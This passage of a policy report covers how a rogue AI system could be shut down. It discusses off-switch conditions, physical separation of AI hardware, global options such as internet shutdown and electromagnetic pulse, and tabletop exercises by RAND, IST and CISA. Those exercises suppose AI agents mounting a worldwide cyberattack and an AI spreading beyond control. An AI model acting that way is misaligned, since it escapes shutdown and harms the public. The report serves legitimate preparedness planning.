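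*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for an off switch to work: people must recognise the danger in time, be able to reach the machines involved, and stop them without causing something worse. According to the paper, these conditions can hold, particularly where a system has clear boundaries and somebody has tested the shutdown procedure. The paper also distinguishes stopping a machine from stopping the process it belongs to. After a technician disconnected the ten racks, the hospitals would still have to repair their systems and close any accounts the agent had opened.

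Designers can make the third condition easier to meet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips out of buildings that house other important computing. If they do share a building, the operator could unplug only certain servers, and inspectors or cameras could confirm it. In Hall B, a camera showing ten unplugged racks would give officials better evidence than a 1.5 MW drop on the campus meter, which could have many other causes.

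A power cut is also mild compared with the options for stopping an AI system that has already spread around the world. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion. Either would do enormous damage to people who had nothing to do with the AI system. That is a strong reason to prepare to stop a system before it spreads, when opening a few circuit breakers might still be enough.

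### What exercises have tested

The exercises held so far have mainly tested how people make decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. According to a newsletter summary, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, intelligence agencies in the scenario take a week to conclude that the attacker is AI, and the players struggled to imagine shutting down the affected networks. The week was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how long real agencies would take. The players' difficulty is more informative, but this account of it is second-hand.

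The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises involving loss of control. Its *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario in which participants played government departments and agencies with ambiguous intelligence about an incident at an AI developer. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises revealed a gap in policymakers' understanding of the consequences.

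Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels that might help officials agree sooner. It runs from normal operation at level 0 to a fundamental failure of control at level 5, where few options for containment remain. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, so a government would have to prepare its orders by then to act in time. But the lower levels are mostly based on counts of incidents across many deployments, so a duty officer could not use them to decide whether to disconnect a particular hall immediately.

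The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also run two exercises with industry, the second of which tested a draft guide to working together on AI security incidents. The exercises' main objectives, listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, concern sharing information and improving companies' response procedures.

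In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant recalls a Washington exercise in which AI experts and current and former officials received an unmistakable warning and agreed to unplug the servers. They shut the system down internationally, but this took them a few months of game time, and by then it was too late. This is one person's recollection of a game with invented rules, so it is weak evidence of the odds in a real emergency.

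All of these were tabletop exercises. A landlord, a utility and a willing tenant could learn more from a one-night live test on a few racks that were doing nothing important. A duty officer would phone in a shutdown order without warning, and observers would time how long the staff took to check the order, find the racks, open the right breaker and prove that the machines were off. The measured times could then replace some of the assumed figures in the timeline.
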